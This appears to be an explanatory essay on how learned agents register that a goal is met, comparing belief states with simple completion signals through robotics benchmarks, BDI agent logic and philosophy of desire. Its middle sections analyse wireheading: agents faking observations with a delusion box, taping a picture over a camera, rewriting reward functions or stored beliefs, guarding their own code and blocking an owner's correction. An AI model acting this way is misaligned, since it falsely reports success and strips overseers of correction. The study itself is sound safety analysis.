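# How learned agents register that a goal is met: belief or internal signal

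## How a learned agent comes to pursue a goal and to stop

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Robots that handle objects and language models that write and run code can both be trained this way. Such a machine is an agent when it chooses its own actions over many steps. An agent that takes on a task has to end it somehow, whether by stopping, going on to the next task, or reporting that the work is done. Researchers disagree about what has to happen inside the agent for it to do this properly. Some hold that the agent must represent the goal as achieved, much as a person believes that the kettle has boiled. Others think a simpler internal quantity is enough. A third group holds that reward shapes an agent during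 training but is not what the agent pursues or consults.

A household robot told to switch on a lamp can do so and then keep driving around the house because it fails to recognise that the task is over (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Done, But Not Sure*). Standard tests often do not distinguish this run from one in which the robot never reached the lamp.

The goal condition is a fact about the room, namely that the lamp is on. The robot's belief that the lamp is on is a state inside the robot. It may be right or wrong, and looking at the lamp should update it. A completion signal is any quantity inside the robot whose change ends the pursuit, which could be the belief or a timer. The completion report is what the robot says or writes about whether the task is done.

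| What happens | Lamp | Belief that it is on | Completion signal | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot flips the switch, looks, and stops | on | present | ends the task | "done" |
| The robot flips the switch and keeps driving | on | absent, or without effect | never changes | none |
| Sunlight on the shade misleads the camera | off | present | ends the task | "done" |
| A timer runs out after the robot reaches for the switch | on or off | absent | ends the task | "done" |

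Such cases occur in practice. Chen and colleagues ran 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses and gave each model two scores, one for whether the world ended up in the goal state and one that also required a correct final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal state about equally often (40.4% and 39.9% of episodes), but on the stricter score they got 37.1% and 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it ran out of steps without reporting anything, mostly because it was still navigating. The scores measure only behaviour, so a missing report could mean that the model had no belief that the goal was met, or that it had that belief but the belief didn't affect its actions.

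### Policy, reward and value

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary in a form suited to robots. A policy, written π(u | x), gives the probability of each action u in each state x. In a recent robot, the policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. The reward signal is a single number that the agent receives after each action. For the lamp, it might be 1 at the step when the lamp comes on and 0 at every other step.

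A value function estimates the reward still to come from a given state:

V(x) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy never makes a mistake. A state one action away from a lit lamp is then worth 1, a state two actions away 0.9, and a state three actions away 0.81. Value rises as the robot gets closer, before any reward arrives, which makes it an obvious candidate for an internal sense of progress. But it measures future reward, not whether the lamp is on. Once the lamp is lit and no more reward is available, the value drops to 0, the same as in a room with no working lamp, so a low value alone cannot distinguish a met goal from an unreachable one.

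Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. Occasionally the robot hits the switch and receives a reward. A common type of algorithm compares what the robot received with what the value function predicted (the difference is the prediction error). It then changes the network's weights so that actions become more probable if they led to better outcomes than expected, and less probable if they led to worse ones. This repeats over a great many runs. Learning is harder when the reward arrives long after the action that led to it, because the algorithm has to determine which of many steps contributed.

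Stopping can be one of those actions. If the reward comes only when the robot stops with the lamp on, training will favour stopping in situations that resemble the ones where stopping earned reward. Training does not constrain how the network recognises those situations. The network might represent the lamp as lit, or it might respond to a patch of bright pixels or to the arm having just finished a certain movement. The reward enters the rule that changes the weights, but it need not be an input to π(u | x). Gammelli and colleagues write, as textbooks usually do, that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". That is a sensible way to set up the mathematics, but it is disputed whether it is also true of the trained network.

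A program can look up whether the lamp is on in a simulator, but often not in a real kitchen, so engineers use a reward model, a learned system that scores behaviour in place of a direct check on the world. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses one to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns images and an instruction into robot movements. A general-purpose vision-language model classifies a video of the robot's attempt as "Success" or "Failure" five times, and the VLA gets a positive reward only if at least four of the five results are "Success". The video is also generated by a learned simulator, so the reward is two steps removed from any real object.

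Such scorers also make errors. *Reward-Zero* (2026) tested models that rate how complete a task looks from a single image, and found that the goal's wording affected the score. When the goal was phrased as an action ("Open the drawer by pulling the handle"), models that first describe the image repeated the goal's language even at 0% completion, which inflated the score. The fix was to phrase the goal as an end state, such as the drawer being fully open. A mismatch between the score and whether the goal is met leaves room for wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward by acting on the process that produces it.

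### What is left when the reward stops

Most deployed language-model agents receive no reward while they work. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer freezes the model's weights at deployment, so an agent that solves a hard request today has to work it out again if the same request comes back tomorrow. The description is accurate, though the three writers have an interest in the problem because they work for a company that builds memory systems for agents. In their experiments with a simulated bank, the agent has only its tools and the conversation while a task runs. The verdict on whether it succeeded comes after the episode ends.

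An "internal signal" at this stage must therefore be a quantity that the network learned in training to compute from what it has observed, not the reward signal itself.

Some agents do receive a score while they work. *PARL* (2025) has a language model play simple games such as Blackjack and writes the rewards of the current episode into its prompt. In *Reward Engine* (2026), an agent with fixed weights builds its own scoring checks and reads the results as it works. *Infrathon* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, has a judge run hidden tests on each solution and send feedback, which the agent uses to revise and resubmit. In each case, though, the agent receives the score as another input and still has to use what it has learned to decide when to stop.

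Robotics offers learned completion signals that are simple enough to analyze. *SEES* (2026) adds a small extra output, a "head", to a trained robot policy and trains only the head. The training target rises from 0 to 1 over a window of 32 video frames around the moment of completion. In use, the system declares a subtask complete when the head's probability is at least 0.95 for three steps in a row. For demonstrations of a single action, *SEES* treats the last recorded frame as the moment of completion. From these, the head learns what the end of a demonstration looks like, which matches the goal condition as long as the demonstrators stopped when, and because, they had succeeded.

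Some systems use a cruder signal. The one in *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (2026) compares the current camera image, pixel by pixel, with stored images of past successes and stops the robot when the correlation passes a threshold. Some policies have no completion output. *ReViP* (2026) counts such a policy as having declared completion when its actions no longer change much, and notes that this label describes the policy's behaviour and does not mean the model made a decision.

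### Belief states

Robotics also has an exact notion of belief, thinner than the everyday one. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Gammelli and colleagues set out the rule for keeping it up to date, the Bayes filter, which has two steps. The prediction step carries the old belief through the action just taken. The correction step then brings in the new observation z:

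new belief(x) = η · p(z | x) · predicted belief(x)

The new probability of a state is proportional to its predicted probability times the likelihood of the observation in that state. The constant η only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the lamp example, with invented numbers, the robot is certain that the lamp is off and presses a switch that works 80% of the time, so the predicted probability of "on" is 0.8. The camera then shows a bright shade. A lit lamp looks bright 90% of the time, and an unlit one looks bright 20% of the time because of sunlight. Multiplying each predicted probability by the chance of a bright image gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for "on" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "off". After scaling these to sum to 1, the robot's belief that the lamp is on is 0.95. If the shade had looked dark, the belief would have fallen to 0.33, and another press would make sense. A second bright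 image would raise the belief from 0.95 to 0.99, but only if the two images are independent given the state of the lamp. If the same sunbeam brightened both, the second image would add much less, and the robot should have counted the sun as part of the state.

This is useful because a robot sees only part of its world. Different states can produce the same image, so the robot also needs its history of actions and observations to estimate which state it is in. A distribution also records how unsure the robot is, which lets a planner choose an action just to find out more, such as turning round to look at the lamp again. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the model gets a single first-person image at each step, and its only memory is a record of up to 20 turns. Once it has turned away from the lamp, its image may be the same whether the lamp is lit or unlit. Any policy that acts differently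 in these two cases must be using information kept from earlier steps.

However, an agent need not use a probability distribution to track whether its goal is met. Updating one exactly is infeasible for most realistic problems because the computation grows rapidly with the number of possible states, so practical robots use approximations. A network trained end to end may have no explicit filter, and whether it learns an internal equivalent during training is an empirical question.

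### Ways of ending a task

Agents end tasks in several ways, only some of which commit the agent to a claim about the world. The simplest is a stop action. The robot agent in *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026) calls a tool named finish_episode to end an episode. It never sees a score, and if background checks end the episode first, it gets only a neutral notice that the episode is over. The paper bases success rates on the environment's labels, regardless of what the agent says about its performance.

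Some agents must also report a status. Chen and colleagues require a final report with a status such as success, fail, on, off, open or closed, which a fixed rule then compares with the simulator's hidden state. In *Echo* (2026), the robot policy outputs two extra numbers with each batch of actions, one for "stop" and one for "failure". For a humanoid robot, *HODAgent* (2026) relies on a written prompt instructing the model that seeing the target or having issued a command is not enough evidence of completion. A separate review at the end treats the list of completed subtasks as a list of attempts.

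Software agents mostly end a run with a closing message. According to Anthropic's *agent loop* documentation, which covers agents built on its Claude models, the program keeps calling the model as long as its output requests a tool. The first output with only text ends the loop. GitHub's *agent loop* page describes the same rule for its coding assistant. The program thus treats the absence of a tool request as completion, and the final text usually doubles as the completion report. The model can also stop for reasons that have little to do with the task. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* warns that Claude sometimes ends its turn with an empty response when the developer has been inserting text after every tool result, because the conversation has set a pattern of ending there.

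A step limit can also end the task instead of the agent. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns, and a run that hits the cap can finish with no final response. *EmbodiedBench* (2025), a test of robot agents in simulation, allows 15 steps for manipulation tasks and 30 for longer household ones. It also ends the episode after more than ten invalid actions, or when the model submits an empty plan because it wrongly assumes the task is complete.

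When one model gives short commands to another, the system also needs a way to determine when each command should end. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared a fixed number of steps, a running time estimated in advance by the commanding model, and a success detector that judges whether the robot has carried out the command. The detector did consistently well and tolerated moderate error, but it was a second model with privileged access to the simulator's state, which real robots don't have. Developers are working on detectors that rely on cameras instead. Google's *Video understanding* guide describes a robotics model that sorts a video into one of five brackets of completion and identifies the moment when, for example, a cup is full.

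### Looking inside the network

None of these endings shows what the network represents. To find out, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). They record activations from many runs with the lamp on and many with it off, fit the classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the network, but not whether the policy uses it. The head in *SEES* is built like a probe, except that its output ends the subtask.

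A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random lamp-on case above a random lamp-off case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC can still stop the robot at the wrong moment if its threshold is badly set.

### What "need" means

A belief-like confirmation, as the term is used here, is an internal state that represents the goal condition as holding, responds to evidence about that condition, and guides what the agent does next. Does an agent need such a state, or is a completion signal that represents nothing about the lamp enough?

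"Need" has three senses here, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. In one sense, an agent might need a belief-like confirmation to have a goal at all. A robot could press switches whenever a room is dark without internally representing that the lamp is lit. One can doubt that a lit lamp is its goal, even if the lamps reliably come on. This is partly a dispute about what a goal is, and success rates alone will not settle it.

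A learned agent might need to register that its goal is met in order to stop at the right time. Engineers can test this by putting agents that use timers, image matching or learned heads in rooms where the usual cues mislead, such as a room with a dead bulb or a sunlit shade.

A belief that the goal is met might be needed for people to trust the agent when it says it is done. A robot that is meant to turn on a lamp and stops on a timer may be right in 95 homes out of 100, which could be good enough as a rule for stopping. In the other five, it still gives the same report that the lamp is on, and an owner who is away can't tell whether her home is one of them.

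## The view that an agent must represent the goal as achieved

The clearest statement of the belief requirement comes from research on agents that were designed rather than trained. Around 1990, several researchers were designing software agents with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and they used logic to work out how these should fit together. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) proposed a theory in which an agent's beliefs determine when it may drop a goal. Later work on agents that maximise a score gives a reason for this requirement. An agent that goes only by its readings, with no beliefs about what causes them, can often score highest by faking them.

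### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque's main idea is the persistent goal. A 1994 online guide to theories of agency sets out the conditions in its entry *Cohen and Levesque*. An agent has a persistent goal p if:

- it has the goal that p becomes true at some point;
- it believes that p is not true now;
- it keeps the goal until it believes that p is true, or believes that p never will be.

Let p be "the lamp is on". Under the first clause, the robot wants the lamp on, and pressing the switch is only a way to achieve that. If the switch is broken, the robot still has the same goal and can try another switch by the door. The second clause excludes a robot that enters a room where the lamp is already on, because it has nothing to achieve there. If the switch is a toggle, pressing it would turn the lamp off. The third clause covers stopping. If the lamp comes on while the robot is facing the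 wall, p is true, but the robot doesn't believe it, so it carries on. A household robot that lights the lamp and then keeps driving around may also lack the belief that the lamp is on.

The third clause also lets the robot give up. If the bulb is dead, the robot may stop once it concludes that the lamp can't come on. This leaves it in a different state from a robot that has succeeded, so a robot with a persistent goal could tell its owner whether it had succeeded or given up. The owner could not learn this from a value estimate of zero.

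The same guide lists seven properties that Cohen and Levesque, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, expected of any reasonable theory of intention. One is that agents track whether their attempts succeed and tend to try again if they fail. This is probably the most practical reason to require a belief that the goal is met. To press the switch again only when the first press failed, the robot needs an internal state that differs between success and failure. A record that the arm has finished moving isn't enough, because it is the same in both cases.

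A definition of this kind doesn't show that everything with a goal has beliefs. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, notes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designing artificial agents. Creel also discusses objections by Munindar Singh, the theory's best-known critic. Singh objected that one theorem, which states that persistent goals eventually come true under certain conditions, seems to make them come true even if the agent does nothing. He also found that, under the theory, an agent cannot intend to repeat an action it has just completed, because it would have to believe that the action is not yet done. Creel changes the definition of intention to avoid these results. Neither objection is a reason to let an agent drop a goal because of anything other than a belief.

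### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, varied the conditions for giving up (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it, and a dead bulb does not release it. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes that the goal is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while it still has the goal, so the robot could also stop because its owner has gone to bed and no longer wants the light. For the blind agent, the rule reads, slightly simplified:

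INTEND(lamp on eventually) → [ INTEND(lamp on eventually) until BEL(lamp on) ]

BEL(lamp on) means that the agent believes the lamp is on. It ends the pursuit for all three types.

Assuming that no agent keeps an intention forever, Rao and Georgeff then prove that a blindly committed robot will eventually believe that the lamp is on. The same holds for a single-minded robot if it continues to believe the goal is possible, and for an open-minded one if it keeps the goal. But these results are about the robot's beliefs. To prove that the lamp will be on, Rao and Georgeff have to add an axiom of true beliefs, BEL(φ) → φ, which they concede real agents often find hard to satisfy. They also point out that the theorem holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, so a robot that merely came to believe that the lamp was on would satisfy it.

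Rao and Georgeff's logic distinguishes doing an action from succeeding at it. The agent has to notice that it has pressed the switch, but it need not know whether the press worked. The logic also avoids the old "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent drops a plan because it believes that the plan will achieve its goal. For example, the robot decides to press the switch, predicts that the lamp will therefore be on, and concludes that there is nothing left to do. Rao and Georgeff's agent avoids this mistake because it also believes that the outcome depends on its continuing with the actions it intends. The belief relevant to stopping is therefore that the lamp is on now, rather than that it will be.

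### Wireheading and the delusion box

The difference between a lamp being lit and an agent believing it is lit matters more because most agents can influence their own evidence. A robot, for example, can turn its camera away or cover it. The word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their own brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2013) compares this experiment to the delusion box, a thought experiment about artificial agents. He says the two match exactly for an agent that works for reward, since in both cases the learner's own action raises the reward it receives.

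In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box, a device between the agent and the rest of the world that can replace any observation with any other. They studied ideal agents that always choose the action with the highest expected score. The agent writes the device's program as part of each action, and at first the program passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would rewrite it.

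The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it could earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

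P > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 0.91 if it earns 0.9. An agent that is good at its job therefore has to be more confident about the box before it cheats. But the threshold is below 1 unless honest work is already perfect, and exploring can raise the agent's confidence above any threshold below 1.

The goal-seeking agent is closer to the lamp robot. It gets a score of 1 when it achieves its goal, and each step of delay halves that score. But Ring and Orseau define its goal as a pattern in its observations. If lighting the lamp takes three steps and faking the sight of a lit lamp takes one, the agent fakes it as soon as it gives the box a probability above 1/4. The agent has something its designers would call a goal, but that is not enough to keep it from using the box, because the goal condition in its program is about what it sees.

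An agent that is rewarded for predicting its next observation also uses the box, to feed itself observations that are easy to predict. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It gains most from observations that rule out many theories of its world, and the box can only return what the agent has put into it, so this agent won't use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's own code. In that setting, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves, under certain conditions, like an agent whose sole task is to survive, because it already gets the maximum reward from the box and only has to keep its code intact. It would go on guarding itself for as long as it could, rather than report "done" and shut down.

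The agents are idealised, and Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they fall short of theorems with proofs. They also assume that the agent plans ahead to maximise its score. Whether a trained network does this is a separate dispute, but the reasoning is hard to avoid for an agent that does. If the score depends only on observations, and the agent can choose its observations, nothing in the score favours a lit lamp over a picture of one.

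### Scoring the world through a model

Hibbard introduces his remedy with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this by his mental model of them. He does not want to deceive himself about them, because he would then be worse at looking after them. Images in a film do not change his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

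Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns this into a design with two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes its score from the state of the world according to that model. If the agent cares only about whether the lamp is on, the score is

u = P(lamp on | history) × 1 + P(lamp off | history) × 0

which is just the agent's current belief that the lamp is on.

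This score is still a function of the agent's history, like the score of the agents that use the delusion box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges this, since the score depends on the agent's model and the agent infers that model from its whole history. The difference is that the history includes the agent's actions. A robot that covers its own camera has a record of doing so, and it can use that record in its model to discount what the camera shows next.

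In the second of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable that the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it observes the variable accurately, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It can also set its own observations, but it would then lose track of the variable and average 0.5, so it chooses not to. Hibbard argues more generally that an agent that cares about a fact in the world does better with accurate estimates of it, and so has to keep observing. He notes that this motive disappears once the agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable world.

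This is weaker than a proof that such agents never delude themselves, as Hibbard acknowledges. In both examples, the agent's actions also have no effect on the variable that its score depends on, so unlike the lamp robot, it has to track a fact rather than bring one about.

### The lamp, the camera and the picture

The lamp case shows what happens when the agent can change the fact as well. The numbers are invented. The robot starts with a belief of 0.7 that the lamp is on. The camera reads "lit" with probability 0.95 if the lamp is on and 0.10 if it is off. After a "lit" reading, the belief becomes

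(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 0.665 / 0.695 ≈ 0.96

If the robot stops at a belief of 0.95 or more, it stops here.

Now the robot tapes a picture of a lit lamp over the camera. It knows that the camera will read "lit" whether the lamp is on or off, so both likelihoods are 1:

(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

The reading has told it nothing, and it should not stop. An agent scored on the reading gets full marks.

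A robot that does not learn from a fake reading still needs a reason to keep its camera clear. Looking does not raise its belief on average either. A "dark" reading would lower the belief to about 0.11, and the average over both possible readings, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.7. Looking helps because the robot can act on what it sees. Suppose the switch is a toggle that always works, and the robot presses it only after a "dark" reading. The lamp then ends up on if it was on and read "lit" (0.665), or if it was off, read "dark" and the robot pressed the switch (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), for a total probability of 0.935.

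| Plan | Chance that the lamp ends up on | Expected score if the agent is graded on the camera reading |
|---|---|---|
| Look, and press the toggle if the reading is "dark" | 0.935 | at most 0.95 |
| Tape the picture over the camera and stop | 0.70 | 1.00 |

An agent prefers to look if it judges plans by whether the lamp is lit, but prefers the picture if it judges them by whether it gets a "lit" reading. This is because even a lit lamp gives that reading only 95% of the time.

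### Agents that keep their current reward function

The camera is only one place to interfere. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the information that goes into the reward function, as the delusion box does, from tampering with the function itself. The function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and a capable agent might rewrite it. If people train the function with their feedback, the agent might influence the people. (The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reserves "wireheading" for rewriting the function's source code. The broader sense used here includes the picture over the camera.)

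Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would raise the reward it observes. They draw the possible causes as a diagram, with arrows running from the agent's actions to its reward. If no path leads from an action through the reward function to what the agent is maximising, the agent has no instrumental goal to change the function. If there is a path, such a goal is possible but may not exist.

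One way to remove the path is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. They call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to several earlier writers. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for state S under a function with settings Θ. An ordinary agent planning at time t scores a later state at time k as R(Sₖ; Θₖ), using the settings that will be in force at time k. The modified agent scores it as R(Sₖ; Θₜ), using the settings in force at time t.

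Suppose the lamp robot has ten steps left and receives a reward of 1 for each step with the lamp on. It could also edit its reward program to return 100 at every step, whether or not the lamp is on. The ordinary agent values the edit at about 1,000 and lighting the lamp at about 10. The modified agent uses its current program to score the future in which it has edited the program and the lamp is still off. That score is 0, so it lights the lamp.

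This reasoning does not by itself involve a belief about the lamp. If today's function takes the camera image as its input, the picture of a lit lamp also gets the full score under today's function. To prevent this, the function has to score the lamp's state as the agent estimates it, which brings back something like Hibbard's model. Everitt and colleagues also propose separate design principles for the function and for its inputs, and claim that combining them can remove both motives, however capable the agent becomes.

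One possible drawback is that the agent has a motive to prevent its owner from correcting the function if the current function would give a low score to the future that follows the correction. Everitt and colleagues also count preventing such corrections as a form of tampering.

### False beliefs and poor models

A belief can be false. If a visitor tapes the picture over the camera and the robot has no information about this, its belief rises to 0.96 regardless of the lamp's actual state. The robot then stops and reports success, as a robot scored on the reading would.

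Having a belief still gives the robot something to correct. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that something is covering the camera, and that a covered camera would read "lit" whether or not the lamp is on. A "lit" reading then raises its belief to only 0.92, short of the 0.95 it needs to stop, so it has a reason to look at the wall for the lamp's glow. But this works only if its model includes ways its own sensors can fail, such as a covered camera.

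Hibbard replies to the worry about accuracy that agents with bad models will fail in ways much simpler than wireheading, so everyone needs good models anyway. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This reply is partly right, but a robot whose model treats pictures of lit lamps as lit lamps would tape a picture over its camera believing it had lit a lamp, and to its owner this would look the same as wireheading.

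Someone must also connect the words "the lamp is on" to part of a model that the agent has yet to learn. In Hibbard's design, the designer writes a specification, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that matches. The match may fail if the room has two lamps or the model has no separate variable for lamps. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching methods exist but does not give their details. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

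### Agents that change their own beliefs

An agent that can tamper with a camera might also tamper with its beliefs. If the lamp robot stores its belief as a number, it could set the number to 1. Ending the pursuit this way would satisfy Rao and Georgeff's first theorem as written.

The reply is that the robot must judge the edit before making it, using its current beliefs. By those beliefs, the lamp would still be on with probability 0.7 after the edit, and the robot would no longer look. Looking first raises that probability to 0.935, so the robot declines the edit. This works only if the robot's goal is for the lamp to be on. An agent built to maximise the stored number itself would make the edit. Giving an agent a belief is therefore not enough to prevent such edits. The agent must use the belief to estimate how the world will go, and must not aim for a high value of the belief itself.

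Hibbard proves more generally that an agent that can rewrite itself will not change what it values. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that the environment has no access to the agent's program. Ring and Orseau dropped the last assumption, which is a strong one, in the second half of their paper because real agents are part of the world they act on. A robot's memory, for example, is a physical object in its environment.

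An agent can also tamper with its beliefs in subtler ways. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accepts Hibbard's point that an agent scored on its model of the world has no incentive to delude itself directly. But an agent that also has to learn what to value might shift the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy. For example, a robot unsure whether its owner wants the lamp on or just wants quiet might avoid asking, if quiet is easier to provide.

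Hibbard starts from the human case, which is mixed evidence. He says that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, from his model of the world, what addiction would do to his health and his marriage. But people with equally good models do become addicted, and Everitt and colleagues cite reports that patients with electrodes in their brains behaved somewhat like the rats. People are also prone to wishful thinking. *The role of goals in belief selection* repeats an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason: if I think it is going to rain, and that I will get wet if it does, I should believe that I will get wet, even if I don't want to. People don't always follow this norm. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, surveyed the proposed remedies and concluded that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for rational self-improving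 machines above a certain level of capability.

### Which agents need the belief

The argument from tampering is strongest as an answer to what it takes to have the lamp as a goal. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on a rationalist website, imagines a machine that fires a laser at anything its camera registers as blue. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* then has someone alter the lens so that yellow things register as blue. The machine now shoots at yellow things, and nothing in its program treats this as a mistake. A version with human-level intelligence would notice that its vision had changed and know that it was failing to get rid of blue. One can say that the second machine has the goal of minimising blue, and it is much less clear that the first one does. The goal-seeking agent with the delusion box is like the first machine in this respect. (Wittgenstein raised a related difficulty for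 Russell, who had identified what a person desires with whatever brings the desire to an end.)

The argument applies only to agents that plan ahead, can affect their own evidence, and would choose to do so if it raised their score. A lamp robot that runs on a timer never tapes a picture over its camera, because it doesn't plan. The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the delusion box alone most of the time, even though it has no particular goal for the world. A designer can also sometimes put the camera and the reward program out of the agent's reach. The argument does support the claim that a planner of this kind can aim at the lamp, rather than at its reading of the lamp, only if it represents the lamp as something that could be off while the reading is "lit".

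The support for this view is weaker when an owner wants to know whether to trust an agent's report that it has met its goal. The agent's belief helps her only if it is usually true, and Rao and Georgeff needed a separate axiom for that. She also needs the report to reflect what the agent believes.

Whether a robot stops at the right time depends largely on the room. Suppose one robot stops at the first "lit" reading, and another starts with a belief of 0.7 that the lamp is lit and stops when that belief passes 0.95. If the camera has a clear view, both stop at the same moment. An engineer would see no difference between them until something blocked the camera's view of the lamp.

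## The view that an internal signal is enough

A thermostat stops the heating when the room is warm, but few people would say it believes anything about the room. Those who think an internal signal is enough see agents with goals as more complicated versions of a thermostat. Some internal quantity keeps the agent going until it changes, and nothing inside the agent has to represent the goal condition. The idea is older than learning machines and began as an attempt to say what a desire is without mentioning anything the desirer has in mind.

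### Russell's behaviour-cycles

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell began with the example of a hungry animal, which moves about until it gets food and then goes quiet for a while. He called this a behaviour-cycle, a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or another cycle interrupts it. He defined the cycle's purpose as the result that ends it, and said that the animal desires that result while the cycle is in progress. He stressed that he meant nothing more by "purpose" or "desire".

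For Russell, discomfort drives the cycle. By discomfort he meant the property some sensations have of causing movements that are likely to end them. A pleasant sensation causes no movement, or only movement that prolongs it. Desire is therefore, in his words, "a push, not a pull". He credited these definitions to the animal psychologist Edward Thorndike, although *Russell and Behaviorism* (2022) points out that Thorndike's own versions do not mention "mental occurrences". Reinforcement learning also developed in part from Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat what has brought them satisfaction.

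Russell had two reasons for leaving the thought of the goal out of the definition. One was instinct. He thought it obviously untenable that an idea of the end result moves birds to mate, build nests and sit on their eggs. The other was psychoanalysis, which had persuaded him that people are often wrong about what they want and that their behaviour is a better guide. In his account, conscious desire adds a true belief about what will end the discomfort. But he held that such a belief may well be mistaken, and the cycle runs and ends without it.

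A lamp robot built on Russell's plan would have a number that stays high and keeps the wheels turning while the light sensor reads "dark". When the sensor reads "bright", the number drops and the robot stops. On this account, the robot desires whatever makes the number drop.

### The punch in the stomach

In *Philosophical Remarks*, Ludwig Wittgenstein objects to Russell's account. Suppose I want an apple, and someone punches me in the stomach so that I lose my appetite. The punch brought the cycle to rest, so on Russell's account I wanted the punch all along. Wittgenstein also notes that people sometimes say they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them, which makes no sense on Russell's account.

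Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, distinguishes two conditions that Russell conflated. The fulfilment condition of a desire is what would make it come true, and the satisfaction condition is what would end the wanting. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats one and is still hungry, her desire is fulfilled but not satisfied. If she gets a cheese sandwich instead and is content, her desire is satisfied but not fulfilled. For the lamp robot, the goal condition is the fulfilment condition, and whatever changes the completion signal is the satisfaction condition. If the robot's timer runs out while the lamp is still off, only the satisfaction condition is met.

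Oddly, Russell himself had used much the same argument in 1913 against William James, who thought that an idea of his dog amounts to knowledge if it leads him to the dog. Russell imagined setting out to find his dog in the next street and falling into a coal-cellar, where the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog without having known where it was. In *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, Griffin (2015) asks why Russell thought his own theory was safe from this objection, and looks for a defence on his behalf.

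The most promising defence relies on the word "tends". One could say that the purpose of a cycle is the result that tends to end cycles of that kind, and looking for an apple rarely ends with a punch. Griffin replies that this assumes we already know which cycles are apple-seeking. To find out how a kind of behaviour tends to end, we must first sort behaviour into kinds, but the theory sorts it by how it ends. In his example, someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and takes an apple, making the same movements as someone who wanted an apple from the start.

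The defence also gives the wrong goal for agents that regularly fail. On this theory, a police force that rarely catches anyone would want criminals to escape, and someone who sets out to do 75 push-ups but always gives up at 50 would have wanted to do 50. A robot whose battery usually dies before it finds the lamp would have a flat battery as its goal. Russell would call the flat battery an interruption, but an observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell an interruption from an ending unless she already knows what the robot was trying to do.

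### Reinforcement as a second condition

The philosopher Jamie Whyte, in *Success Semantics* (1990), and *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), added a condition that deals with the punch. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs it like this. A state of affairs G is what a desire D is for if:

- D causes an action, the action causes G, and G puts an end to D;
- the ending of D makes D more likely to cause the same action in future.

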